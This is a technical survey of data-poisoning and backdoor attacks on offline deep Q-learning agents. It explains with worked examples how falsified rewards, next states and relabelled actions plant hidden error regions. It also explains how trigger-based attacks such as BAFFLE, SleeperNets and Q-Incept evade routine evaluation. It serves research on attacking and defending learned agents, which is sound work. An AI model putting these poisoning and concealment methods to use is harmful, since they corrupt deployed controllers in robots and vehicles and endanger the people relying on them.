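# Poisoned training logs in offline deep Q-learning: how they plant error regions, and how to search a trained Q-network for them

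## Offline Q-learning, poisoned logs and what counts as an error region

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that bring in as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns by trial and error, acting in its environment and adjusting to the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, which may come from human operators, older controllers or other agents, and does not act in its environment until training is over. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is useful because new experience is expensive to collect in robotics and dangerous to collect in driving or healthcare, while old records often already exist.

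An agent that learns only from records has no way to check them, so anyone who can change the records can change what it learns. Altering or adding training records for this purpose is called data poisoning. In deep Q-learning, a neural network (the Q-network) scores the possible actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. An attacker can try to keep the scores sound in most situations but make them favour bad actions in a few. Roughly, those situations form an error region.

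### How a network learns Q-values from a log

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. Each step (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition, and the sequence of transitions from one run is a trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

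The optimal Q-function, Q*(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Its largest value over the actions is V*(s), the value of the state. Q* satisfies an equation that links each state to the ones that follow it:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. An agent that knew Q* would need no further planning. It could follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

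Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. For each logged transition the algorithm computes a target,

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

and moves the network's estimate Q(s,a) towards it. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and training lowers the average of its square, or of some similar penalty, over the log. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network rates the best action in the next state at 50. The target is then 50.5, and an estimate of 40 has a TD error of 10.5. In practice the 50 comes from the target network, an older copy of the Q-network with frozen weights, so that the target does not shift at every update.

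Only the reward and the next state in this calculation come from the log, and the network estimates the rest. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the decision process that the log describes, provided that a table holds the values and training samples every record indefinitely. In that process, the probability of each next state is its frequency among the logged transitions. If somebody has edited the log, Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values of the process that the edited log describes.

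Most experiments in this field use either Atari video games or D4RL, a collection of logged data for simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper. An Atari game has a short list of actions, so the agent can compare their Q-values directly. Because a robot's motor commands are continuous, a second network, the actor, learns to produce actions to which the Q-network gives high Q-values.

### Coverage and extrapolation error

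The maximum in the target covers all actions, including ones that nobody tried in s′. The network has to estimate the values of those actions from whatever similar records it has, and its estimates can be badly wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues named this extrapolation error and demonstrated it with DDPG, an extension of deep Q-learning to continuous actions. In one experiment, two agents trained on the same million Hopper transitions, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained only on expert data soon began to take actions the expert never took. It failed to learn the task, and its value estimates diverged.

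An online agent that overrates an action will try it and see the true result. An offline agent can't make this correction, and taking the maximum over actions makes the error worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that maximises Q-values drifts towards unfamiliar actions whose values are wrongly high.

How exposed an agent is depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the states and actions that the learned policy will meet. One measure is the concentrability coefficient. For each state–action pair in the log, the pair's share of the learned policy's steps is divided by its share of the log, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. A pair that makes up 2% of the policy's steps and 0.01% of the log has a ratio of 200. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning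 Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound on the error in Q-values that grows in proportion to this coefficient. The coefficient leaves out pairs that are missing from the log, where the ratio would be infinite, so if anything it understates the exposure.

Three algorithms that guard against extrapolation error recur in the poisoning literature. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), from the 2018 paper on extrapolation error, rules out unfamiliar actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple version for Atari. A second network estimates how likely each action was under the policy that produced the log, and the maximum is taken only over actions whose likelihood exceeds a set fraction of the most likely action's. Raising that fraction from 0 to 1 moves the algorithm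 from plain Q-learning to imitation.

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the network rates highly and pushes up the values of actions in the log. If the penalty is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

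Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unlogged action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum with a separate estimate V(s′), fitted to an upper expectile of the logged actions' Q-values, which is an average that gives more weight to higher values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an expectile setting of 0.5 yields the mean of those Q-values, settings near 1 approach the highest, and 0.7 is a compromise. IQL then learns its policy by imitating logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q-values exceed V(s).

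All three algorithms are conservative, meaning that they lower the value of actions the log represents poorly, or avoid them. They were designed for gaps in data that nobody has tampered with. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CS-GBA* that such methods implicitly assume a benign dataset. If an attacker writes an action into the log often enough, all three algorithms treat it as well represented.

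### A definition of an error region

Write g(s) for the greedy action in state s, the one the trained Q-network rates highest. For a chosen margin ε, the error region is the set of states

{ s : V*(s) − Q*(s, g(s)) > ε }.

V* and Q* refer to the real environment and the true reward, regardless of what the log contains. For BCQ, IQL and methods with an actor, g(s) should be the action the policy takes, which need not be the one with the highest Q-value overall. The margin excludes mistakes between actions of nearly equal value, since these hardly matter.

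The difference V* − Q* measures the value lost by making one mistake and then acting optimally, but a greedy policy repeats its mistakes. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain, where eating brings an immediate reward and a 50% chance of moving permanently to a bad state. In their example, eating once and then acting optimally loses ε. A policy that eats whenever it can loses ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as much at γ = 0.99. A small gap can therefore add up to a larger loss in a state the agent keeps returning to.

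Some failures are easier to describe by where they lead. Given a set of unsafe states (the robot has fallen, the car has left its lane) and a probability η, the companion definition is

{ s : P(s′ is unsafe | s, g(s)) > η }.

Neither set contains the other. A robot arm that wastes energy may be in the first set without ever being in danger. A car already skidding towards a wall may be in only the second, because no action would have saved it. The two sets also differ when the reward function leaves out something people care about.

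A wrong Q-value does not by itself put a state in either set. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 8. A network that rates them 110 and 108 is off by 100 on each but still picks the right one, whereas ratings of 8.9 and 9.1 are each off by only 1.1 but lead to the wrong choice. The relevant quantity is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which gives *Increasing the Action Gap* its title. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that an estimate can be quite inaccurate over a large part of the state space without changing the greedy policy.

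A bad greedy action does imply an inaccurate Q-value. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the loss from a greedy choice is at most the error in the best action's Q-value plus the error in the chosen action's. So wherever the greedy action is worse than the best action by more than ε, at least one of those two Q-values is off by more than ε/2. A search for bad Q-values could in principle find every error region of the first kind, but it would also turn up many harmless states.

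The definition depends on V*, which is unknown for most interesting tasks, so people who test policies use a substitute. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) records one definition of a bug as a case where another policy does better. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) flag a start state if a rival agent's total reward from it exceeds the tested agent's by more than a margin the tester sets. Their experiments set the margin to zero, so any shortfall counted. Because they assume deterministic environments, a better run by the rival proves that the tested agent could have collected more reward. A worse run is much weaker evidence that the tested agent did well, since the rival may share its weakness.

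### Who can alter the log, and to what end

A backdoor is hidden bad behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the first backdoor attack on offline datasets, assumes that the attacker can be anyone able to alter and publish a dataset, either as its provider or maintainer. In *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a legitimate contributor to a crowdsourced dataset or one that several institutions share. This contributor also has a valid way to request the deletion of some of the contributed records, and uses it to strengthen a backdoor that was weaker when the provider audited the agent.

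Papers differ in what they let the attacker change. Zhao and colleagues allow changes to the state, action and reward of up to about 5% of the transitions. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a weaker attacker who can change only the rewards. The broadest version is in a paper on defence, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which lets the attacker change all four parts of a transition, including the next state, and also add or delete records. It separates tampering during data collection, where one early change can affect the rest of the trajectory, from edits to a finished dataset, which affect only the transitions that the attacker changes. This distinction matters when counting changes, because a defence that tolerates ten altered transitions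 may not tolerate ten altered trajectories.

The attacker cannot change the training code or how the environment works, but can use the dataset to train a private agent as a stand-in for the victim's. Most of these attacks do so. Gong and colleagues, for instance, train an agent to collect as little reward as possible and copy its actions into the poisoned records.

They write the attacker's two aims as one quantity to minimise:

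Σ Dist[π(s), πₙ(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s+δ), π_w(s)].

Here π is the victim's policy, πₙ is a normal policy, π_w is the deliberately bad one, and s+δ is the state s with the trigger added. The first term expresses the aim of normal behaviour in ordinary use, and the second expresses the aim of failure when the trigger is present. The same two aims apply to a region without a trigger, except that the failure should occur in certain ordinary states instead of triggered ones. The aims conflict because the network uses one set of weights for all states, so records meant for one part of the state space can shift values elsewhere.

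The attacker also has to show the agent the trigger after deployment, for example as a small sign by the road. Zhou and colleagues object that control over both training and deployment is a lot to assume, and their own attack needs no trigger. However, their attack aims for low reward everywhere, so it gives up the first aim, and a routine evaluation would show the damage.

### Why ordinary tests can miss a planted region

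Ordinary training faults also produce error regions, but these tend to occur where data are thin, and conservative algorithms exist to limit them. An attacker chooses the location of a planted region, and false records in the log support it. The training loss there may look normal, because a network can closely fit the values implied by the false records and so have small TD errors on them.

An adversarial perturbation attack targets a clean network by altering what it observes at run time, for instance by adding noise to an image, computed to change the greedy action. It exploits the network's sensitivity to small input changes, which nobody planted. A planted region is in the weights because of particular training records, so retraining without those records should remove it. If the region lies among ordinary states, the attacker doesn't need to alter the inputs at all. The two can be hard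 to tell apart from the policy's behavior alone, so an input that makes a policy fail is evidence of an error region but rather weak evidence of poisoning.

The usual check before deployment is to run the policy in normal conditions and average its return. Gong and colleagues assume developers do just this. The arithmetic explains why it can fail. By a standard result, which *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* states as a lemma, the return a policy loses relative to the optimum equals

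(1/(1 − γ)) × the average of V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

where the average runs over the states the policy itself visits, with early steps weighted more heavily. Take γ = 0.99, a task on which the best policy earns a discounted return of 300, and a region that accounts for one visit in 100,000. If each mistake there costs 10, the expected loss is 0.01. If each mistake forfeits the whole 300, the loss is still only 0.3, a tenth of a percent, and the normal variation between runs would probably hide it. With a trigger that never appears during testing, the region's share of visits is zero and so is its contribution to the loss.

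Whether a region stays hidden thus depends on the test as much as on the network. In their threat model, Wang and colleagues run the trigger as part of the audit and call a backdoor concealed only if the resulting drop in return stays within a tolerance the provider has chosen. In one of their configurations, IQL on Hopper, the drop was already 26% before any deletion request, so they count the backdoor as not concealed for any provider with a tolerance below 26%.

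## How altered transitions change Q-values

A two-state task shows how false records change a policy. The agent's only action in s1 leads to s2 with reward 0. In s2, the agent can go right, which ends the run with reward 1, or left, which ends it with reward −1. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return from s1 is 0.9.

The log has many accurate records of "right" but only two of "left", and an attacker adds eight false records of "left". If the learner keeps its Q-values in a table, Q(s2, left) converges to the average of the ten targets for "left". The target for a record that ends the run is its reward.

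Suppose the attacker writes a reward of +2 into the false records. Then

Q(s2, left) = (2 × (−1) + 8 × 2) / 10 = 1.4.

"Right" is worth only 1, so the greedy policy turns left, and the true return from s1 falls from 0.9 to −0.9.

No legitimate reward in this task exceeds 1, so a developer could spot the +2 or clip it. If the eight records have rewards of +1 instead, the average is (−2 + 8)/10 = 0.6, and the policy still turns right. Adding more +1 records doesn't change that, because the average stays below 1 as long as one true record of "left" remains.

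The attacker can also falsify the next state. Suppose the eight records keep the reward of +1 but list s1 as the next state, as if turning left sent the agent back to the start. Their targets now include the value of s1, which is 0.9 times the best value in s2. If "left" is the best action there, each false target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × Q, and averaging in the two true records gives

Q = 0.6 + 0.648Q, so Q ≈ 1.70.

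The attack succeeds even though every reward looks legitimate. Under the edited log's transitions, an agent can cycle between s1 and s2 forever and collect +1 per cycle, but in the real task the first left turn ends the run.

| The eight false records of "left" | Q(s2, left) | Greedy action in s2 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | −1 | right |
| Reward +2, run ends | 1.4 | left |
| Reward +1, run ends | 0.6 | right |
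| Reward +1, next state s1 | 1.70 | left |

### Rare actions and upstream states

The number of false records the attacker needs depends on how many true records of "left" the log holds. At a reward of +2, the attacker needs more than twice as many false records as true ones, so five are enough if the log holds two true records. If it held 1,000, the attacker would need 2,001. The version with the false next state needs about 2.5 false records for each true one. Logs from competent operators contain few examples of bad actions, so the actions an attacker most wants to promote often require the fewest false records.

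An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also suggests this. They grouped logged steps into clusters of similar behaviour and found the sequences of clusters that occurred least often. They then changed the states and actions in those sequences by at most 5% so that they resembled common ones. Altering 1% of the data in this way cut returns by an average of 83% across four tasks and four learning algorithms, including CQL and BCQ. Altering sequences with high Q-values did less damage, probably because such behaviour occurs often enough in the log for the agent to learn it anyway. The attack did not change the rewards, so the results are evidence of which parts of a log are vulnerable, but they do not test the averaging in the example.

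The error also spreads to earlier states. After the +2 attack, the learner values s1 at 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 instead of 0.9, although the attack changed no records of s1. This can mislead the agent in a state s0 that comes before s1. One action in s0 ends the run with reward 1, and the other leads to s1 with reward 0. The second action is worth 0.81, so the agent should take the first. But the inflated value of s1 makes the second action appear to be worth about 1.13, so the agent gives up a certain reward of 1 and moves towards the bad turn.

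So s0 is in the error region for any margin below 0.19. Every record of s0 is accurate, so a developer who noticed the bad choice there and inspected those records would find nothing wrong. s1 stays outside the region because, although its return has fallen sharply, no better action is available there. Each step back multiplies the inflated part of the value by γ, so the effect fades quickly at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 more than a third of it remains after 100 steps.

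### The smallest change that installs a chosen policy

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a log and a target policy π†, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the logged rewards that makes π† the learner's only optimal policy. The learner in this analysis estimates transition frequencies and average rewards from the log, then solves for the best policy. Tabular Q-learning would arrive at the same values, by the convergence result of Fujimoto and colleagues.

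Write r⁰ for the list of original rewards, r for the altered list, and P for the transition frequencies in the log. The attacker minimises the size of r − r⁰ subject to three constraints, which hold for every state s and action a:

R(s,a) = the average altered reward logged for (s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε, for every a other than π†(s)

The last line requires the target action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by a margin ε in every state. The second line can therefore use the target action's value in place of the usual maximum, which makes all the constraints linear. The problem is then convex, so standard software finds the true minimum.

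For any policy the attacker picks, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The proof uses the fact that, for fixed transitions, every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. The attacker can therefore set the Q-values to ε for target actions and 0 for all others, then compute the rewards that produce them. These rewards are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, they are 0.01 and −0.09.

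These rewards are tiny, yet they work where the +1 rewards in the two-state task failed. Ma and colleagues' attacker may rewrite every reward in the log, including the ones for good actions, whereas the attacker in the two-state task had to outweigh accurate records that stayed in place. A cap on rewards therefore protects much better against someone who controls a small part of the log than against someone who controls all of it.

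Ma and colleagues also bounded how much an attacker must change the data, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Let Δ be the margin ε plus the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's value in the clean Q-table falls below that of the best other action. The smallest total change that works is at least ½(1 − γ)Δ times the number of records of the least-logged state–action pair, and at most ½(1 + γ)Δ times the number of records in the whole log. The bounds are far apart, but both are proportional to Δ, which an attacker can compute from the clean data before changing anything.

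In the simplest experiment, an agent earns 1 for staying in its current state and 0 for moving to the other. Swapping those rewards in a log of four records made it always move. In a grid world, the attacker wanted the agent to take a short path through two cells that each carry a penalty of 10, and to follow the clean policy everywhere else. The attack that minimised the sum of absolute changes altered only one reward, adding 3.27 to the reward for going "up" in the terminal state, compared with an original total of 105.

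This works much like the false loop in the two-state task. In this grid world, the agent stays in the terminal state forever, so raising one reward there adds to the return at every later step. Discounting makes an early arrival more valuable, so the agent crosses the two low-reward cells to get there sooner. Deep Q-learning code usually adds no future value after a record that ends a run, which would block this attack unless the attacker also removed the end marker.

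In a test with a simulated vehicle, the learner fitted a linear model of the motion and a quadratic cost. The attacker had to change only 10 of the 400 rewards to make the vehicle steer to the attacker's destination. In all of these tests, the attacker knew the learner's algorithm and had the full dataset. The learner was much simpler than a Q-network, and the tabular analysis assumes that the log contains every state–action pair at least once.

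### Falsifying where actions lead

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who leaves the rewards alone and changes the transition probabilities as little as possible to make a target policy the best by a margin ε. The victim plans in the altered environment and maximises average reward per step, without discounting. According to the paper, the results can be translated to attacks on a logged dataset.

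Transitions are harder to work with than rewards. Changing them also changes how often each policy visits each state, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and the problem is generally no longer convex. Sometimes it has no solution. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the next states cannot give one policy an advantage.

The paper's simplest construction leaves the target actions' transitions unchanged and redirects the competing actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy, so that every alternative seems to lead somewhere bad. This splits the attack into a small convex problem for each competing action in each state. The false loop in the two-state task instead made the bad action look good by giving it an attractive destination.

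On a chain of four states, reward attacks worked at every margin tried, whereas transition attacks became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. With 100 states, solving the general problem took about 157 seconds for transition attacks and less than one second for reward attacks. An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions has more options. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extended the analysis to that case.

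For agents that learn online in repeated episodes, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are bounded, changing only the rewards or only the actions cannot guarantee a successful attack. Changing both can steer any learner that learns at a near-optimal rate to any target policy, and the total amount of manipulation needed grows with the square root of the number of steps. When rewards are unbounded, changing them alone is enough. The setting differs from a fixed log, but the result is similar to that of the two-state task, where changing bounded rewards worked only if another part of the record was changed too.

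Unlike false rewards, false next states can be exposed by two checks. In a log of complete trajectories, the next state in one record should match the state in the following record. Each transition should also be physically possible; a robot, for example, cannot jump across a room in a single step. An attacker who adds whole trajectories can pass the first check but must still make each transition plausible. Zhou and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible sequences during training, but only as future work.

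Attackers can also use false transitions to target a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes such an attack, which injects crafted transitions into newly collected fine-tuning data.

### How a few altered records become a region

In a table, a false record affects the state–action pair it describes and, through bootstrapping, the states that lead there. A neural network adds a sideways spread, because it uses the same weights for every state. One training step on a record changes the weights by ηδ∇Q(s,a), where η is the learning rate, δ is the TD error and ∇Q(s,a) is the direction in weight space that raises Q(s,a) fastest. To a first approximation, the Q-value of some other pair (x,b) then changes by

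ηδ ∇Q(s,a) · ∇Q(x,b).

The dot product measures how much the two Q-values depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero for two different entries in a table. In a network it can be negative, and it tends to be large for states the network represents similarly, such as two video frames that differ by a few pixels.

As a rough illustration, suppose that false records raise Q(s2, left) by 2.4, from −1 to 1.4. In some nearby states the overlap with "left" is half as large, so the value there rises by 1.2, while the value of "right" doesn't change. If "left" is truly worth 0 and "right" 1 in one of these states, the estimate for "left" becomes 1.2 and the greedy action changes from "right" to "left". If the true values are −1 and 1, the estimate for "left" rises only to 0.2 and the greedy action stays correct. The edge of the error region therefore depends on the action gap as well as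 on similarity.

If the log contains accurate records of "left" in the nearby states, training on them lowers the value again, and the network may learn to separate those states from s2. Without such records, nothing corrects the error. A rarely logged action therefore takes few false records to corrupt at a single state, and the error also spreads further. Conservative algorithms give only limited protection, because the false records count as support for the action.

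Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose which records to alter by estimating each record's influence on the trained weights. They approximate this influence by |δ| × ‖∇Q(s,a)‖, where δ is the TD error, and then simplify this to |δ| alone. Their attack makes the largest changes to the records with the largest TD errors, under a limit on the total change.

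On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a CQL agent scored 3,718 when trained on clean data. In the most damaging setting, random noise lowered the score to 3,152. Well-aimed changes to randomly chosen records lowered it to 2,129. Changes of the same size to records with high TD errors lowered it to 929, and changes scaled to the TD error lowered it to 681. IQL scored lower on clean data, but its score fell less, from 1,779 to 1,197.

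The comparison supports the idea that some records have much more influence than others, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of an error region. The approximation drops the term that describes how records interact during training, and Qiu and colleagues measured only total return, which cannot show how far the damage spreads from any one altered record. They also designed their attack to cause general failure. An attacker who wanted a confined error region would need to check the neighbouring states and perhaps add accurate records around the region's edge.

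### Making poor policies look good without knowing the learner

Ma and colleagues' attacker had to know how the victim learns. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces the policy contrast attack, which assumes only that any competent offline algorithm will find nearly the best policy among those the log supports. If the altered rewards make a poor supported policy look best, the victim's choice of algorithm should matter little.

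The attacker trains a poor policy by reversing the sign of every reward, and also trains several good policies (five in the main experiments). The attacker then compares each logged action with what these policies would do in the same state. If the action is close to the poor policy's, the attacker raises its reward, with a larger increase for a closer match. If it is close to a good policy's, the attacker sets its reward to a fixed low value. If it is close to both, the attacker raises the reward.

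The experiments covered six combinations of D4RL dataset and learning algorithm, and the attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. The attacker's budget equalled the amount of change needed to reverse a random 30% of the rewards. The scores below use D4RL's scale, on which 100 roughly matches an expert. TD3+BC is an actor-based method with an added training term that pushes it to imitate the log.

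| Dataset and learner | Clean | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
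| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The attack beat random reversal on five of the six datasets. Two attacks adapted from online learning each outperformed it on one dataset, and one of them cut the score on HalfCheetah medium-replay to 1.7. Only raising rewards or only lowering them worked much less well than doing both.

The Walker2D medium row is perhaps the most informative. Its data come from a single policy of middling skill, and reversing every reward lowered CQL's score only from 81.8 to 67.7. An algorithm that stays close to the log can imitate little besides that policy, so the rewards hardly matter. The medium-replay logs contain good and bad behaviour from many stages of training, so the rewards determine which behaviour the agent copies. To plant an action that the log barely contains, an attacker would probably have to add records of it as well as edit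 rewards. The policy contrast attack requires access to the full dataset, and it lowers overall performance without controlling where the failures occur.

### What fixed and bounded rewards cannot do

Early trigger attacks tried to make the agent take one chosen action in triggered states by giving that action a fixed reward of +c and any other action −c. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that no choice of c makes this work in every environment.

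They built two counterexamples. In the first, the attacker's chosen action earns only c, while an alternative earns more than 2c whenever γ exceeds 0.5, so raising c doesn't make the agent prefer the chosen action. In the second, the agent can take a fast or a slow route to the finish. The bonus for passing through triggered states makes the slow route more rewarding, which harms the agent's ordinary performance and so reveals the attack.

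The SleeperNets attack instead adjusts the reward to the state that follows. In a triggered state the reward is

1 − γV(s′) for the chosen action, and −γV(s′) for any other.

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. The learning target adds γV(s′) back, so the two terms cancel and the target is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, regardless of what happens next. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, stops the altered values from propagating back to ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues proved that any optimal policy in the altered process always takes the chosen action when the trigger is present and remains optimal when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally.

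The altered rewards can grow without limit. If the next state is worth 50 and γ is 0.99, the reward for the chosen action has to be −48.5, which would stand out in an environment whose rewards run from 0 to 1. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) used this weakness in a second impossibility proof in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. In their counterexample, the chosen action ends the run with no reward, and the alternative earns 1 at every later step, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9. An attacker who stays within the environment's reward range can raise the chosen action's value to at most 1. Forcing the agent to take the action during training doesn't help, because it leaves the action's value unchanged.

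In their solution, Q-Incept, the attacker finds a step where the agent did something valuable, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the chosen one. The good next state stays the same, so the chosen action now appears to have led there. Adding the largest legitimate reward makes the chosen action worth 1 + 9 = 10 in the counterexample, compared with 9 for the alternative. This relabelling misstates where the chosen action leads, just as the false next states did in the two-state task. To pick the most useful steps, the attacker trains a separate Q-network on the agent's experience.

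The two-state task also shows why triggers make the attack easier. Relabelling eight true records of "right" as "left" would give Q(s2, left) = 0.6, which is still too low, because the two true records of "left" lower the average. States with an artificial trigger have no true records to lower it.

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept in seven environments, keeping rewards within their natural range. At the higher of two poisoning rates, it produced the attacker's chosen action in every triggered state in five environments, four of them Atari games. Its success rate was 93% in a network-defence simulation and 62% in a highway-merging task. Under the same limits, SleeperNets succeeded 0% of the time in the game Frogger and 1.5% in highway merging. Without its relabelling step, Q-Incept's success rate in the network-defence task fell below 5%, so the attack depended mostly on the false link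 between action and outcome.

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both attack agents during online training. The attacker has access to the training machine, reads and edits each finished episode before the agent learns from it, and can respond to the agent's progress throughout training. Someone who poisons a fixed log gets only one attempt and has to estimate the values in advance. The two counterexamples about reward size concern the decision process itself, so they also apply to a poisoned log that describes the same process. The success rates are weaker evidence about offline Q-networks because neither attack was tried on one. The tested agents used PPO, which adjusts a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

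## Planting a region that a trigger opens

The BAFFLE attack by Gong and colleagues works on a finished log, unlike SleeperNets and Q-Incept. Two later attacks, CS-GBA and UBA-ORL, build on BAFFLE's design. All three use a trigger, so the log has no accurate records of states containing the trigger to offset the false ones.

A trigger changes what the agent observes, while its real situation stays the same. If s is the true state and s+δ is the observation with the trigger added, one triggered decision loses

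V*(s) − Q*(s, g(s+δ)).

The error region is therefore a set of observations. A robot can be well balanced and moving normally when it receives one of them.

### How BAFFLE builds its false records

The attacker first has to find out which actions are bad in each state. Even the low-reward actions in the log may be reasonable, because the log usually comes from a policy meant to earn high reward. Gong and colleagues therefore reverse the objective of an ordinary offline algorithm and run it on the same log, so that the agent learns to collect as little reward as possible. An online agent with this objective would fail at once and learn little about other states, but the log covers many states in which an agent can learn to fail. On Hopper the reversed agent earned 252, compared with 3,559 for the best normal agent. In a driving simulator it earned −143, compared with 440.

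The attacker then picks transitions at random, 10% of the log in the main experiments, and changes three parts of each:

- The state gains the trigger. For the robots, this means setting three velocity readings to their median values in the log. For the car, it is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of a 48 × 48 image.
- The action becomes the one the reversed agent would take in that state.
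- The reward becomes the 75th percentile of all rewards in the log, which is attractive to the learner without being unusual.

Gong and colleagues don't describe changing the next state. If it stays as logged, the bad action appears in the record to lead to the state that the good action actually led to. The same kind of false link let poisoning succeed with ordinary-looking rewards in the two-state task, and it would help explain why the attack doesn't need extreme rewards.

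Keeping the logged actions and lowering their rewards whenever the trigger is present would be simpler, but it makes the agent avoid those actions without drawing it to a bad one. Suppose four actions in a triggered state are worth 10, 9, 8 and −50, and the attacker lowers the first to 0. The greedy policy switches to the action worth 9 and loses only 1. To make the agent take the worst action, the attacker has to raise that action's learned value above the other three. Against a conservative algorithm, the action also has to appear in the log.

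### What BAFFLE's trigger did

Gong and colleagues attacked nine offline algorithms, including BCQ, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, on four tasks. The agent controlled a simulated robot in Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and kept a car in its lane in Carla-Lane. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed on average only 3.4% worse than agents trained on clean data. The drop in performance was largest on Hopper, at 9.6%, and it grew as the poisoning rate rose towards 40%.

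When the trigger appeared once, for 20 consecutive steps, performance fell by an average of 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on Half-Cheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% on Carla-Lane. These percentages use a scale on which zero is the reversed agent's return. A full robot run lasts 1,000 steps, so the trigger was present for about 2% of it. Spreading 20 single-step triggers across the run reduced performance by only 28.3% on Hopper, 12.9% on Half-Cheetah and 14.9% on Walker2D. A robot can often recover from one bad action, but it may already be falling after 20 in a row.

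In a control experiment, showing the trigger for a single step every 20 steps reduced clean agents' performance by 3.3% and poisoned agents' by 27.4%, so the trigger does not simply confuse any network. Adding sensor noise to the trigger hardly changed its effect, so the planted region extends at least slightly beyond the exact trigger values.

The averages need some care because five of the nine poisoned agents on Carla-Lane earned less than 50 even without the trigger, so they had barely learned to drive. With the trigger, the other four lost between 9.1% (IQL) and 54.4% (BCQ) of their reward, or about 34% on average.

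The changed rewards also explain only part of the result. Behavioural cloning copies the logged actions and ignores rewards, yet it lost 59.9% on average, more than CQL (49.5%) or IQL (53.0%). It has no Q-values to corrupt, so the replaced actions must have caused the loss. Algorithms that partly imitate the log, such as TD3+BC, are presumably vulnerable to both changed rewards and replaced actions. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that changing rewards barely affected backdoors in Decision Transformers and similar models, which learn to predict the logged actions from the preceding sequence.

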